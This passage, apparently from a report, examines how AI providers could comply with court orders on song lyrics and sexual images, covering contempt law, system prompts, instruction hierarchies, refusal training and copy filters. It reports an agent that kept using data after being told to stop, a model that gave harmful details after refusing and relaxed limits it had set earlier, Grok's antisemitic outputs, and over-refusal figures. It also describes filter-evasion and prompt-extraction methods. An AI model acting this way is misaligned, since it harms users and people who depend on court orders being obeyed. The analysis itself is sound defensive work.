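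Both sides can also cite earlier Supreme Court decisions. In *Taggart v Lorenzen* (2019) the court said contempt is inappropriate if there is a "fair ground of doubt" about whether the conduct was wrongful. But in *McComb v Jacksonville Paper* (1949) it held that an employer could be in civil contempt for inventing new ways to underpay its workers, even though the original order did not specifically prohibit those methods. The court could also reject "spirit" as a test and still rule against Apple, on the grounds that a high enough commission amounts to prohibiting the links.

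The result will matter most for deliberate workarounds. Suppose a US injunction bars a chatbot from "displaying" nine lyrics, and the provider adds a feature that sings them. If Apple wins, the music publishers may have to ask for a new order that mentions sound. If Epic wins, the provider could already be in contempt. The case matters much less for ordinary failures to block a lyric, because printing a banned lyric violates both the letter and the spirit of the order.

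### Results and reasonable efforts

An order can require a result, in which case any banned output is a breach, or it can require reasonable measures, in which case a provider is in breach only if it did too little. The Munich and Amsterdam orders are worded to require a result. The EU ban on nudification systems and Anthropic's agreement with the publishers focus on safeguards. The difference is smaller in practice, because courts often consider the provider's efforts when they decide on a penalty.

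Germany does this by requiring fault. Its Constitutional Court decided in 1966 that courts may impose these fines only on someone who is to blame for the breach. Negligence is enough, and a company is at fault if its managers failed to organise or supervise its work properly. A single verse of "Bochum" would still breach the Munich order, but OpenAI could avoid a fine if it had done everything that could reasonably be expected. Its excuse would be much weaker if GEMA had already reported the same problem. Doing nothing is also risky, since German courts interpret a duty to refrain from something as including a duty to take active steps to end a continuing infringement.

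In the Netherlands, by contrast, each breach triggers the penalty automatically once the claimant has formally served the order, whether or not anyone was at fault, and the money goes to the claimant. A company that cannot comply has to go back to court and argue that the penalty should be suspended, reduced or cancelled. The Benelux Court of Justice, which interprets the penalty rules shared by Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg, has held that compliance counts as impossible if it would be unreasonable to expect more effort and care than the company has shown. A company's efforts can therefore count in its favour in the Netherlands too.

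The Amsterdam penalty is also per day, so one banned image costs xAI as much as 10,000 on the same day. Suppose Grok receives a million relevant requests a day and produces a banned image for one in a million of them. At least one banned image would appear on about 63% of days, and xAI would reach the €10 million limit after roughly 158 days. A daily penalty is therefore harsh on a large service that very rarely produces banned images, but does little to deter more images after the first each day.

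Dutch courts interpret a prohibition in light of its purpose, but they find a breach only when there is no serious doubt that the act falls under the prohibition. The purpose can also show what a badly drafted order means. The English text of the Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026) orders X's Irish company to confirm that it has complied with "the prohibition under 5.6", but paragraph 5.6 concerns the US company and contains no prohibition. The judge evidently meant 5.8, which forbids the Irish company from offering Grok on X while Grok violates the bans.

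In the United States, the claimant has to prove civil contempt by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. Good faith alone is usually not a defence. But several appeals courts, including the Ninth Circuit, accept substantial compliance as a defence, meaning that the provider made every reasonable effort to comply and committed only a few technical violations. A provider whose model reproduced five lyrics in a million answers could argue that it meets this test. The claimant could reply that reproducing a whole song is more than a technical violation, because the order was meant to prevent exactly that.

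*Capconvert v Brown* shows that trying to comply with an order may not prevent a finding of breach. Benjamin Brown left the marketing agency Capconvert and started a competitor. After the court issued a restraining order, he told an AI agent to "Stop working" and to disable its scheduled jobs, but the agent kept accessing and using Capconvert's data. Brown called this a background process and said he had not used the data himself. In July 2026 the magistrate judge found that he had violated the order, and said the distinction between his actions and his agent's "rings hollow", as Faegre Drinker reported. The judge also gave no weight to his claim to be "merely a lay person", because nothing suggested he had asked a technical expert whether his method would work.

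The order expressly barred Brown from using such agents at all, so the decision does not make every stray output a breach. But a provider that adds a line to the system prompt has, like Brown, given an instruction and still needs to check that the system follows it. The provider also can't plead a lack of technical expertise.

### Is perfect compliance impossible?

xAI and the X companies told the Amsterdam court that a 100% guarantee of compliance was technically impossible. As a general statement about image models this is plausible, since they respond to an unlimited variety of requests. But, as Amsterdam District Court noted, it contradicted the companies' claim that Grok could not produce the images.

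The judge also found gaps in the evidence. The companies had described measures for Grok on X and on its website, but apparently not for the separate app. They had not tested prompts giving a child's age, because such prompts are prohibited, so they had little basis for saying that those prompts would never work. They had rerun Offlimits' prompts and reported that Grok on X refused them, but the judge was not satisfied. That caution was right, because a model that refuses a prompt once may accept it on another try.

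None of this settles what should happen to a company that has done everything it can but admits its safeguards are imperfect. One answer is that it can always comply by switching the function off. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes a provider doing something like this. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. Anthropic could not sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It had restored access by 1 July, after training a classifier to block the specific method of bypassing its safeguards that had prompted the order.

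So when compliance is called "impossible", it is usually impossible only while the product stays available. LG München I noted that researchers had found no complete way to stop models from reproducing training data, but it still issued the injunction. OpenAI had warned that a ban on copies in its models would force it to stop operating in Germany. The court evidently treated this as hardship rather than impossibility, and was not persuaded.

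The argument is stronger for OpenAI than for xAI. Grok can answer questions without editing photographs of real people, so removing that kind of editing would leave most of the service intact. ChatGPT can't function without producing text, so a complete ban on nine songs could deprive German users of the whole chatbot if no filter or change to the weights worked well enough.

US courts faced a similar argument from Napster, a service that let people copy music from each other's computers. In March 2001 Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ordered it to block songs that the record companies identified. The companies had to supply each song's title, artist and at least one file name, and Napster had three business days to block the song. Its first filter searched for file names, so users got round it by misspelling the names. Napster later introduced audio fingerprinting, which recognises a recording from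 its sound, and said the new system was more than 99% effective.

Patel ruled in July 2001 that this was not enough, and that Napster had to keep file transfers switched off until it had made every effort to get infringing copies down to zero. Blocking 99% of attempts would still let through 10,000 copies in every million. The Ninth Circuit upheld the decision in 2002 but described the duty less strictly, saying that Napster had to do "everything feasible" to block the songs the record companies had identified.

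This standard is demanding, but it doesn't require the impossible. Patel believed Napster could still improve its filter, so a company with the same success rate and no better technology available would have had a stronger case. She was deciding whether the service could operate, not whether Napster was in contempt. A low miss rate would not be enough for an AI provider under a similar order if it had chosen not to use a better filter that was available.

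### A specification for nine lyrics

Suppose OpenAI wants to turn the Munich order into a specification that its engineers can implement and a tester can check. The table shows one possible version, with illustrative numbers that no court would have to accept.

| Point | Rule | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Exact text | 15 or more consecutive words from one lyric are a breach; a reviewer decides on 8 to 14 | Software compares the texts, ignoring capitals, punctuation, line breaks and spelling variants |
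| Altered versions | A breach if at least 20 words from any 25-word stretch of a lyric appear in the same order within 35 words of output | Software aligns the two texts |
| Translations | A breach if the output follows four or more consecutive lines of a lyric | A bilingual reviewer decides |
| Quotation | Titles and phrases of up to seven words are allowed, but nothing longer, even in a review | Same as for exact text |
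| Summary | Descriptions of a song's story, themes or style in new words are allowed | Out of 1,000 lawful requests, the system may refuse at most five |
| Conversations | All replies in one conversation count as one output | The tester joins the replies before comparing |
| Products | ChatGPT's website and apps, custom chatbots and the API, with every model offered in Germany, including later ones | The tester repeats the tests on each |
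| Copies in the model | The model must also pass without its safeguards | OpenAI switches off filters and the system prompt for the test |
| Errors | No breaches in response to plain questions; at most one in 1,000 answers when the tester tries to get round the safeguards | For plain questions, 20 per song, each asked 100 times, giving 18,000 answers |
| Deadline | Three working days for outputs and for each reported miss; six months for copies in the model | The tester checks on those dates |

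The 15-word limit comes from the shortest passage that LG München I protected, four lines of "Männer". The court also protected the 25-word chorus of "36 Grad". A reviewer looks at shorter passages too, because copyright has no fixed minimum. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Infopaq* (2009) that even 11 words can be protected if they express the author's own creativity. Ignoring spelling variants matters because ChatGPT spelled the last word of the chorus of "Es schneit" three different ways in one output.

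The rule on altered versions covers changes that would defeat a search for exact text. If a model replaces four evenly spaced words in a 25-word chorus, the longest unchanged run is about five words, too short to count as a breach under the exact-text rule. But the other 21 words remain in the same order, which is enough for a breach under the rule on altered versions. Neither rule would detect a version in which the model replaced nearly every word with a synonym, though a court might still recognise the original in it.

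The order may cover translations, since it covers adaptations and German copyright law treats a translation as an adaptation. But GEMA's questions were in German and did not ask for translations, so OpenAI could argue that a translation does not share the core of the proven infringement. It is safer to treat translations as covered. Assessing them takes human judgement, however, so they would be a poor fit for an order that relies on automated checks, like the one in *Glawischnig-Piesczek*.

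The rule on quotation is strict because LG München I rejected OpenAI's reliance on the right to quote, which lets a critic reproduce part of a song to discuss it. The court reasoned that a quotation must serve a purpose, such as explaining a statement or defending an opinion, and that a model cannot have one. ChatGPT therefore could not rely on this right to quote a verse of "Bochum" in a review it wrote, although a newspaper could. As a side effect, users lose such quotations. A US order might allow longer quotations because the fair use exception in US copyright law is broader.

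The injunction allows no errors. A clean result on 18,000 answers cannot prove that the true error rate is zero, but it would help show that OpenAI had been careful. The limit is more lenient for attempts to bypass the safeguards because, in the court's view, responsibility may shift to a user who provokes an output. In court, OpenAI gave the example of a riddle of 13 small tasks whose answers together formed lines from "Atemlos" and "36 Grad". The tester should leave out prompts like this, because the user builds the text piece by piece and the result doesn't show what the model has memorised.

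The test of the model without its safeguards is the least conclusive, because under LG München I's broad definition of a copy, a model could pass every question and still contain the lyrics. OpenAI would need more thorough tests to make a convincing case that the lyrics were gone.

The three-day deadline comes from the Napster injunction and is realistic for a filter. The six months are the period LG München I refused to allow OpenAI, though GEMA could agree to it in a settlement. Without GEMA's agreement, OpenAI would have to change or withdraw the model as soon as GEMA began enforcing that part of the order, or risk a fine for each breach.

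## System prompts and refusal training

System prompts and refusal training leave the nine lyrics in the weights, so they can help OpenAI obey the Munich ban on outputs but not the ban on copies inside the model. Changing the system prompt is faster than refusal training because a new line can be in place within hours of an order.

### How an instruction reaches the model

The provider's software joins the system prompt, the conversation so far and the user's new message into one sequence of tokens, with markers showing where each part starts and who wrote it. The model computes the probabilities for the next token from the whole sequence. A line such as "Do not reproduce the lyrics of 'Atemlos'" works only by making a refusal more likely and the song's first words less likely.

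Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its chatbot. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) has versions from 30 October and 9 November, which mix prohibitions with product information and advice on tone. Anthropic can also add a reminder to a conversation when a classifier detects a problem. One reminder is called "ip_reminder", where "ip" presumably stands for intellectual property.

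Changing a system prompt is quick because engineers only have to edit, test and release some text, and the weights stay the same. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that two new models handled conversations about suicide and self-harm less well than earlier ones, and had room for improvement on child safety. It addressed most of these problems by updating the system prompt on its website, and left training fixes for future models.

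### Training a model to rank instructions

A ban in the system prompt is of little use if a user can cancel it by asking. Providers therefore train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks instructions by which to follow when two conflict. OpenAI ranks the provider's system message first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's message, and finally text from tools such as web search.

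Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, a paper from OpenAI, write this as a rule. Let $B_0$ be the set of all possible responses, and let $C_i$ be the responses that satisfy the instructions at level $i$, counting down from the top. Then

$$B_i = \begin{cases} B_{i-1} \cap C_i & \text{if some response satisfies both} \\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the system prompt forbids any answer containing the lyrics of "Atemlos". If the user asks for an English summary of the song, the model can satisfy both instructions and should do so. If the user asks for the lyrics, the model can't satisfy both, so it should ignore the user's request.

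OpenAI's researchers trained GPT-5-Mini on this rule with reinforcement learning. In this method, the model produces several responses, a grader scores them, and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Each task began with a simple instruction, such as never to reveal a PIN. A second model repeatedly tried to write a message that would make GPT-5-Mini break the instruction, and a short program checked whether it had. Some tasks only looked forbidden, and the model failed them if it refused. Without these tasks, it could have scored well by refusing everything. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) describes a similar balance, with half of the user prompts rewritten to conflict with the system prompt.

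The training raised GPT-5-Mini's average score on 16 tests from 84.1% to 94.1%. On conflicts between the system prompt and the user, its score rose from 84% to 95%. Against human testers who adapted their attacks, the model followed the higher-ranking instruction 88.2% of the time, up from 63.8%, but still failed nearly one time in eight. Its general quality also fell slightly, with its win rate against an older OpenAI model in ordinary chat dropping from 71% to 66%.

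### How often models follow a system prompt

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 provides the most useful recent figures because it compares the same models with and without a system prompt. Anthropic sent the models clearly harmful requests in seven languages and counted the answers that gave no harmful help. It also sent harmless requests on sensitive subjects and counted the refusals.

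| Model | Harmless answers, no system prompt | Harmless answers, with system prompt | Wrongful refusals, no system prompt | Wrongful refusals, with system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 0.01% | 0.59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |

For Fable 5.1, the system prompt cut the share of harmful answers from 5.33% to 0.47%. At that rate, a million requests for lyrics would still produce 4,700 banned answers. Anthropic had already trained these models to refuse harmful requests, so the prompt was reinforcing existing behaviour. Models might have less training on a new ban on nine songs, although such a ban is also much easier to state.

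Older models followed their makers' own rules less reliably. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models and found that the best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, averaged 84% compliance with Anthropic's published principles, while GPT-4.1 averaged 79% with OpenAI's. Models sometimes break even very simple bans. In *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), GPT-4o obeyed a single rule against using certain words 95% of the time.

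All four models in Anthropic's table refused more harmless requests with the system prompt than without it. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, help to explain why. They tested 13 models with different kinds of system prompt and separated two quantities. One is how well a model tells unsafe requests from safe ones ($d'$), and the other is its general reluctance to refuse ($c$):

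$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

$H$ is the share of unsafe requests the model refuses, $F$ is the share of safe ones it refuses, and $z$ converts a share into a position on the normal curve. The prompts mostly changed $c$. Average $c$ was 0.553 when the prompt stressed answering and 0.302 when it stressed refusing. If $d'$ stays at 2.4, a typical value in the study, the lower $c$ raises refusals of unsafe requests from 74% to 82% and refusals of safe ones from 4.0% to 6.7%. More precise wording also made models refuse more without reliably making them better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones.

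So a provider that makes its ban stricter after a model outputs a lyric it should have withheld should expect the model to refuse more lawful questions about songs. Anthropic's figures suggest that this increase can be small for a strong model. Gupta and Tanwisuth tested the three most advanced models in their study on only 28 to 30 requests each, so their results are better evidence about smaller models.

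### Long conversations and long lists

Models follow instructions less reliably as a conversation gets longer. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) simulated conversations in which the user set rules about style or format and asked 50 questions. Averaged over 11 models, accuracy on a single rule fell by 26% between the first answer and the last. It fell by 38% when the user set three rules at the start, and by 63% when the user added them one by one. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, lost at most 12% with a single rule, but 25% and 40% in the two three-rule cases.

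These rules came from users, and most of the models were fairly small, so a leading chatbot may follow a ban in its system prompt more reliably. However, Anthropic's reviewers found a related problem in Fable 5.1, which sometimes relaxed a limit it had set earlier in a conversation. A tester who asks for a lyric only in the first message would miss this kind of failure. Anthropic's software can add a reminder to long conversations to help the model follow its instructions.

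Compliance also depends on the number of rules. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews several studies of this effect. In one, the best of 20 models followed only 68% of 500 simultaneous instructions to include particular words in a report. In another, which tested five models, almost every answer broke at least one rule once there were 80. Compliance with prohibitions seems more robust than compliance with other rules, and it hardly fell when a model had to do a difficult task at the same time. Repeating an instruction at the end of the prompt often restored compliance to 90–100%.

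A system prompt can list nine songs, but a music publisher's catalogue is too long to list. To cover the whole catalogue in a system prompt, the provider would have to ban lyrics in general.

Kutomanov also describes how using a model to judge compliance can overstate it. In one study, 65.7% of answers passed when another model judged whether they obeyed all ten instructions, but only 21.3% passed when a program checked the same requirements.

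### What a prompt can cost elsewhere

In *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs*, Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024) tested whether a short prompt could substitute for unlearning. They told models to answer as if they had never known about Harry Potter, and GPT-4 rated how much familiarity with the books the answers showed. The prompt halved the familiarity score of Llama 2 7B, a small model, and worked better on larger models. GPT-4 with the prompt did better than every Llama 2 model, including those that had undergone unlearning.

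The same prompting approach did not change a small model's responses at all about invented authors it had learned about in extra training. On questions about biological weapons, the approach partly worked, cutting accuracy from 63.7% to 48.7%.

The Harry Potter prompt also lowered Llama 2 7B's score on HellaSwag, an unrelated test of common sense, from 57.7% to 18.9%, below the 25% expected from guessing among its four options. The researchers suggested prompting as a temporary measure until a provider could change the model's weights.

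Later results also showed losses in other abilities. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), a study of what happens when researchers carry out ideas from AI models and from people, includes a table of results for the prompting method on the weapons questions, in which a general knowledge score fell from 61.3% to 41.7%. In a 2026 study that Kutomanov reviews, a rule about the form of the answer cut one model's accuracy on arithmetic problems from 93% to 27%. Anthropic's low refusal rates are encouraging, but they do not measure this kind of loss. To measure it, a provider would need to run its usual ability tests with the new line in place.

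### Problems with legal orders

A system prompt has to describe what it forbids. The instruction "Do not reproduce the lyrics of 'Atemlos'" works only if the model connects the title with the words, including when a user asks for guitar chords or quotes a line without naming the song. The broader instruction "Do not reproduce any song lyrics" avoids this problem but also blocks folk songs that are out of copyright.

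Describing the ban can itself cause harm. If an order protects a private person from a false accusation, the provider has to put the name and the accusation into the system prompt. The provider may publish that prompt, and users can sometimes extract it. A long list of such people would be worse. A general rule avoids naming anyone, but the model may not recognise that a specific claim falls under it.

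The other problem is the API, where customers write their own system prompts. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* gives advice on writing them. A line a provider adds to its own chatbot's system prompt doesn't reach these customers, and Anthropic's tests of its API used no system prompt.

A provider could insert a message that ranks above the customer's instructions. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five levels, with the platform's rules above the developer's system prompt. But the platform's priority over the developer may be the weakest part of the ranking. In tests by Guo and colleagues, GPT-5-Mini scored 86% on conflicts between the system message and the developer both before and after training. Customers can also use their prompts to request falsehoods. Anthropic found that when Fable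 5.1 judged the harm to be low, it went along with such prompts more often than the company's recent models did. This would matter for an order like the one Campact won.

### Grok in July 2025

Grok shows that a provider can quickly change a system prompt after public complaints, and that a change can soon go wrong. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that in early July 2025 xAI told Grok to assume that media viewpoints are biased, and that users complained of a shift to the right. According to eWeek, xAI also told Grok in the prompt to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if they were well substantiated.

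Grok then posted antisemitic comments and praised Hitler. xAI blamed an update late on 7 July that had restored outdated instructions. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI temporarily disabled the chatbot on X, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. The company removed the instructions and published its new system prompt.

A week later, xAI changed the prompts again because the new Grok 4 was searching for Elon Musk's opinions before giving its own and had picked up a meme in which it called itself "MechaHitler". Willison (2025) found that xAI had added a line requiring answers to come from Grok's "independent analysis".

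xAI was responding to bad publicity, and no court had ordered the changes. But the episode has two lessons for a provider under an order. An unrelated software update can undo a compliant prompt, so the provider needs to repeat its tests after every release. A fix can also miss other models. After xAI removed the permission for politically incorrect claims from Grok 3's prompt, The Decoder found a similar one in Grok 4's.

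### How refusal training works

Refusal training changes the model's weights, so the ban also applies when an API customer writes the system prompt. Training takes longer than editing a prompt, and the provider has to repeat it, or check that it still works, for each new model.

The simplest version uses pairs of requests and model answers. For the nine songs, engineers would collect many ways of asking for the lyrics, in several languages, and pair each with a short refusal and perhaps an offer to summarise the song. Training then minimises

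$$L = -\sum_{t} \log P(y_t \mid x,\, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

where $x$ is the request and $y_t$ is token $t$ of the desired answer. If the model gives the first word of the refusal a probability of 0.1, that word adds 2.3 to the total. At 0.9 it adds only 0.1. Lowering the total therefore makes the refusal more likely and every other answer, including the lyrics, less likely.

Providers can then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own answers instead of having it copy fixed ones. This method suits lyrics because a program can check an answer for overlap with the nine texts. Grading sexual images would require a classifier, and the model could learn to exploit its mistakes.

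The grader has to look at the whole answer. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 sometimes refused an explicit request about illegal drugs and then gave related practical details. A model could likewise decline to print the lyrics of "Bochum" and then quote a verse to explain what the song is about. A grader that only counted refusals would record this answer as a success, although it breaches the Munich order.

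### Refusing harmless requests

Refusal training often teaches a model to react to surface features. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", a harmless programming question that a model may refuse because of the word "kill". *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) describes how the harmless parts of banned requests can become triggers for refusal. In requests for the nine lyrics, the word "Text", a song title or a singer's name might become a trigger, and a model could then refuse to say who wrote "Atemlos".

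The usual remedy is to add harmless requests that resemble the banned ones, each with a helpful answer. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) describes a set of 18 types of such requests, including figures of speech, fiction, history and satire. The researchers used one model to write the requests and another to remove any that were harmful, then kept only those that the model being trained had answered properly. A provider could do the same with lawful questions about the nine songs.

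The specification for the Munich order allowed five refusals in 1,000 lawful requests, or 0.5%. With their system prompts, Fable 5.1 (0.34%) and Opus 5 (0.47%) would meet that limit, while Fable 5 (0.59%) and Sonnet 5 (1.54%) would not. But Anthropic's requests covered sensitive subjects in general. Questions about the nine songs are much closer to what the order bans, so a provider would have to test them separately.

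A model that improves on one set of harmless requests may not improve on another. After the training by Guo and colleagues, GPT-5-Mini's score on permitted requests that look forbidden rose from 79% to 100%, but those tests closely resembled the training tasks. On a set from another source, its score fell from 91% to 90%.

Models can get better at refusing harmful requests without blocking more legitimate ones. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra handled unsafe requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol and refused fewer harmless ones. But Anthropic found in June that Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones.

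Determined users can sometimes get past refusals, because the training makes a banned answer less likely but leaves the underlying material in the model's weights. An ordinary question can occasionally produce a banned answer too, so a provider under a strict order will usually also want a filter that checks the model's answers.

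## Filters that match known text

For the Munich order, OpenAI could build a filter that compares ChatGPT's answers with the nine lyrics in the annex. Like a system prompt, the filter would help only with the ban on outputs.

### Windows and fingerprints

The software first removes differences that don't matter, such as capitalization, punctuation and line breaks. It then cuts each lyric into overlapping windows of $n$ words. With $n = 8$, the first window covers words 1 to 8, the next covers words 2 to 9, and so on. A lyric of $L$ words has $L - n + 1$ windows, so a 300-word lyric has 293 when $n = 8$.

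For each window the software computes a fingerprint, a short number that is always the same for the same words. After each new word the model writes, the software fingerprints the latest eight words and looks the number up in the list. A hit means the model has just copied eight words in a row.

To store many fingerprints compactly, engineers often use a Bloom filter, a long row of bits that all start at 0. Adding a window sets a few of the bits to 1, at positions that depend on its words. To check a new window, the software looks at the positions for that window. If any of them is still 0, the window is not on the list. If all of them are 1, it probably is, though other windows may have set the same bits by coincidence. A Bloom filter therefore never misses a stored window but sometimes raises a false alarm. For $N$ windows and a false-alarm rate $f$, it needs

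$$m = \frac{-N \ln f}{(\ln 2)^2}$$

bits. At a rate of 1%, the 293 windows take up about 350 bytes. But a 300-word answer also has 293 windows to check, so about 95% of such answers would raise at least one false alarm. A rate of one in a million cuts this to 0.03% of answers, and the filter still needs only about a kilobyte.

Filters can also handle long lists of text. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) describes a filter built from 800 GB of training text that stored every ten-token sequence occurring at least ten times. The filter was 1.6 GB, and one processor core could check 10,000 sequences in about 50 milliseconds. A music publisher's catalogue is too long for a system prompt but would easily fit in such a filter.

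### Blocking the answer or forbidding the next word

When the software finds a match, it can withhold the whole answer and have the model generate another. If the model assigns the lyric a very high probability, every new answer may contain it too, in which case the user gets a refusal. The software can avoid showing a match as the answer appears on screen by holding back the latest seven words until it has checked the eighth.

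The alternative is to block any token that would complete a stored window. MemFree, the version by Ippolito and colleagues, sets that token's probability to zero before the model picks, so the model has to pick another. The user always gets an answer, and a false alarm results in only one unusual word. But the first seven words of the lyric stay in place, and the model may return to the original straight after the substitute. The forced substitutions can also damage the text. *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found clipped word endings and stray spaces in news text that MemFree had altered.

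### How much a text can change

Replacing a word stops every window that contains it from matching. If someone replaces every eighth word of a 300-word lyric, no eight-word window matches the original, although 263 of the words are unchanged. The table shows the same calculation for other window lengths.

| Window length | Windows in a 300-word lyric | Fewest replaced words that avoid every match | Share of the lyric unchanged |
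|---|---|---|---|
| 4 words | 297 | 75 | 75% |
| 8 words | 293 | 37 | 88% |
| 15 words | 286 | 20 | 93% |
| 25 words | 276 | 12 | 96% |

Shorter windows are harder to evade, but they also match more innocent text. A four-word phrase such as "I don't know why" could come from many songs or an ordinary conversation. Even ten tokens can be too few. Ippolito and colleagues' filter would block "The quick brown fox jumped over the lazy dog", and Zhang and colleagues point to a church whose full name is 62 characters long.

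The table assumes evenly spaced changes, which are harder to detect than random errors. If a model has a 10% chance of getting each word wrong, each eight-word window has a $0.9^8$, or 43%, chance of containing no errors, which leaves about 126 matches in the lyric. At a 30% error rate, about 17 are left. A filter that blocks finished answers would therefore catch most careless versions of a whole song. But a 25-word chorus has only 18 windows, so at a 30% error rate only about one would match.

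Forbidding the next word is riskier because it can produce evenly spaced changes. The method replaces the eighth word, lets the model copy seven more, and then replaces another. The result would still count as an altered version under the specification for the Munich order. With only nine songs to protect, OpenAI could use short windows only to flag suspicious answers, then align each one with the full lyric.

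### Near copies

Ippolito and colleagues tested MemFree on GPT-Neo, an openly available model with 6 billion parameters. Without the filter, the model reproduced more than 12,000 passages of its training data word for word. With the filter, it reproduced four, all too rare in the training data to be on the list.

But many of the new outputs were still close to the originals. The model misspelled a word, changed the spacing or wrote "&" for "and", then continued copying. Most 50-token outputs needed fewer than five changes to pass the filter. The researchers concluded that a filter can stop all exact copying and still give a false sense of security.

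Filters that count tokens instead of words can block too much text in languages other than English. GPT-Neo's vocabulary suits English, so it splits words in other languages into many pieces, and ten tokens may cover only a few words. In a set of Russian reference texts, 43% of the ten-token windows were on the block list, compared with 1–5% in most of the English sets. A filter for German lyrics should therefore count words.

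In *Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models*, Wei, Shi and colleagues (2024) made the first broad comparison of ways to keep a model from reproducing particular texts. They trained Llama 2 7B on news articles until it had memorised them, then tried to stop it from repeating them. Their protection score is the chance that a method beats another randomly chosen method on one of eight measures of similarity. They also tested the model's general knowledge, its answers to factual questions about the blocked articles, and its speed.

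| Method | Protection score | General knowledge | Facts from blocked articles | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6% | 35.3 | 40.5 | 1.00 |
| System prompt | 54.1% | 34.0 | 33.4 | 1.00 |
| MemFree | 24.8% | 35.3 | 36.2 | 0.94 |
| R-CAD | 41.7% | 35.3 | 40.5 | 0.53 |
| Unlearning (highest protection score) | 66.2% | 33.1 | 28.3 | 1.00 |

R-CAD looks up the blocked text most similar to the request and lowers the scores of words that this text makes more likely. It runs the model twice for each token, which nearly halves the speed. It scores 40.5 on factual questions that don't trigger the lookup, but 5.7 when the lookup finds the relevant article.

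MemFree did barely better than no protection, partly because most of the eight measures also count near copies. But the ranking depends on the situation. When the prompt for the larger Llama 2 70B included the articles, as it would after a web search, MemFree scored 62.8% and a system prompt scored 28.4%.

### Rewriting and other newer methods

Zhang and colleagues' method, BloomScrub, deals with near copies by checking the finished answer and having a second model rewrite any passage that matches. It repeats these steps to remove long matches, and can refuse to answer if one remains. The filter that finds matches uses windows of 25 characters and joins overlapping hits into longer quotations.

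In tests on two collections of news articles, about 20% of the unprotected model's answers contained a quotation of more than 100 characters. BloomScrub reduced this to 0.0% on one collection and 0.1% on the other. Quotations of more than 50 characters remained in 10.9% and 5.6% of answers, and refusing to give those answers brought both figures to zero. BloomScrub hardly changed the model's score on factual questions, which went from 47.9% to 47.8% on the first collection, while MemFree lowered it to 45.0%.

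Rewriting suits news articles because copyright doesn't protect the facts in them. It is a poor choice for the nine songs because the Munich order also forbids altered versions, and a reworded lyric may count as one. A provider under that order should refuse or summarise instead.

*CopyShield* (Alshehyari, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) compared three methods that don't rely on an exact list of windows. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on five old novels until it could recite parts of them. Given the start of a passage, the unprotected model reproduced an average of 26.3% of what followed.

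One method, contrastive decoding, trains a small model on the protected books and subtracts its scores from the main model's at each token. This lowered average copying only to 19–20%, and strengthening the subtraction did not help. Refusal training reduced copying to 0.2%, but 58% of the answers to permitted factual questions got stuck in repetitive paraphrases, compared with 10–14% for a different model, Mistral 7B. The third method, a classifier that reads the model's internal calculations before it answers, reduced copying to 2.9%. It also refused 84% of requests to describe events in the books, though an order against copying would allow many such descriptions.

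### Combining models trained on different data

Other methods compare two models instead of checking a list of banned texts. If only one model was trained on a song, the other is unlikely to assign a high probability to the song's exact words. *Strong Copyright Protection for Language Models via Adaptive Model Fusion* (Abad, Donhauser and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea in CP-Fuse, which combines the models' probabilities so that neither model can dominate. The provider has to divide the training data so that only one model is trained on each protected work, which would be difficult for a hit song that thousands of websites quote.

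He, Hayase and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Decoding*, instead pair a strong model with a weaker "safe" one, which has learned only from openly licensed and public-domain text. If $p_r$ is the strong model's probability for a token and $p_s$ the safe model's, the combined probability is

$$p^* = \frac{1}{Z}\, p_s^{\,w}\, p_r^{\,1-w}$$

where $w$ is the weight of the safe model and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose only two words can come next, and the strong model gives the lyric's next word a probability of 0.99 while the safe model gives it 0.01. With equal weights, the combined probability is 0.5. Over 50 tokens like this, the chance of an exact copy falls from 61% to about one in a quadrillion.

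The software recalculates $w$ for each token to stay within a budget that limits how far the output can depart from the safe model. It saves unused budget for later tokens, and starts with a smaller budget if the prompt looks like a text the strong model has memorised.

He and colleagues tested the method on 16 novels still in copyright, with Llama 3.1 70B as the strong model. They treated the safe model's overlap with the novels as unavoidable and measured how much of the strong model's extra copying each method removed. The table gives the best results among settings that removed at least 75% of this extra copying. A simple system prompt never reached 75%. TokenSwap takes the probabilities of common words such as "the" from the smaller model.

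| Method | Share of factual claims that are correct | Fluency (out of 5) | Time compared with the strong model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe model alone | 0.09 | 3.00 | Not given |
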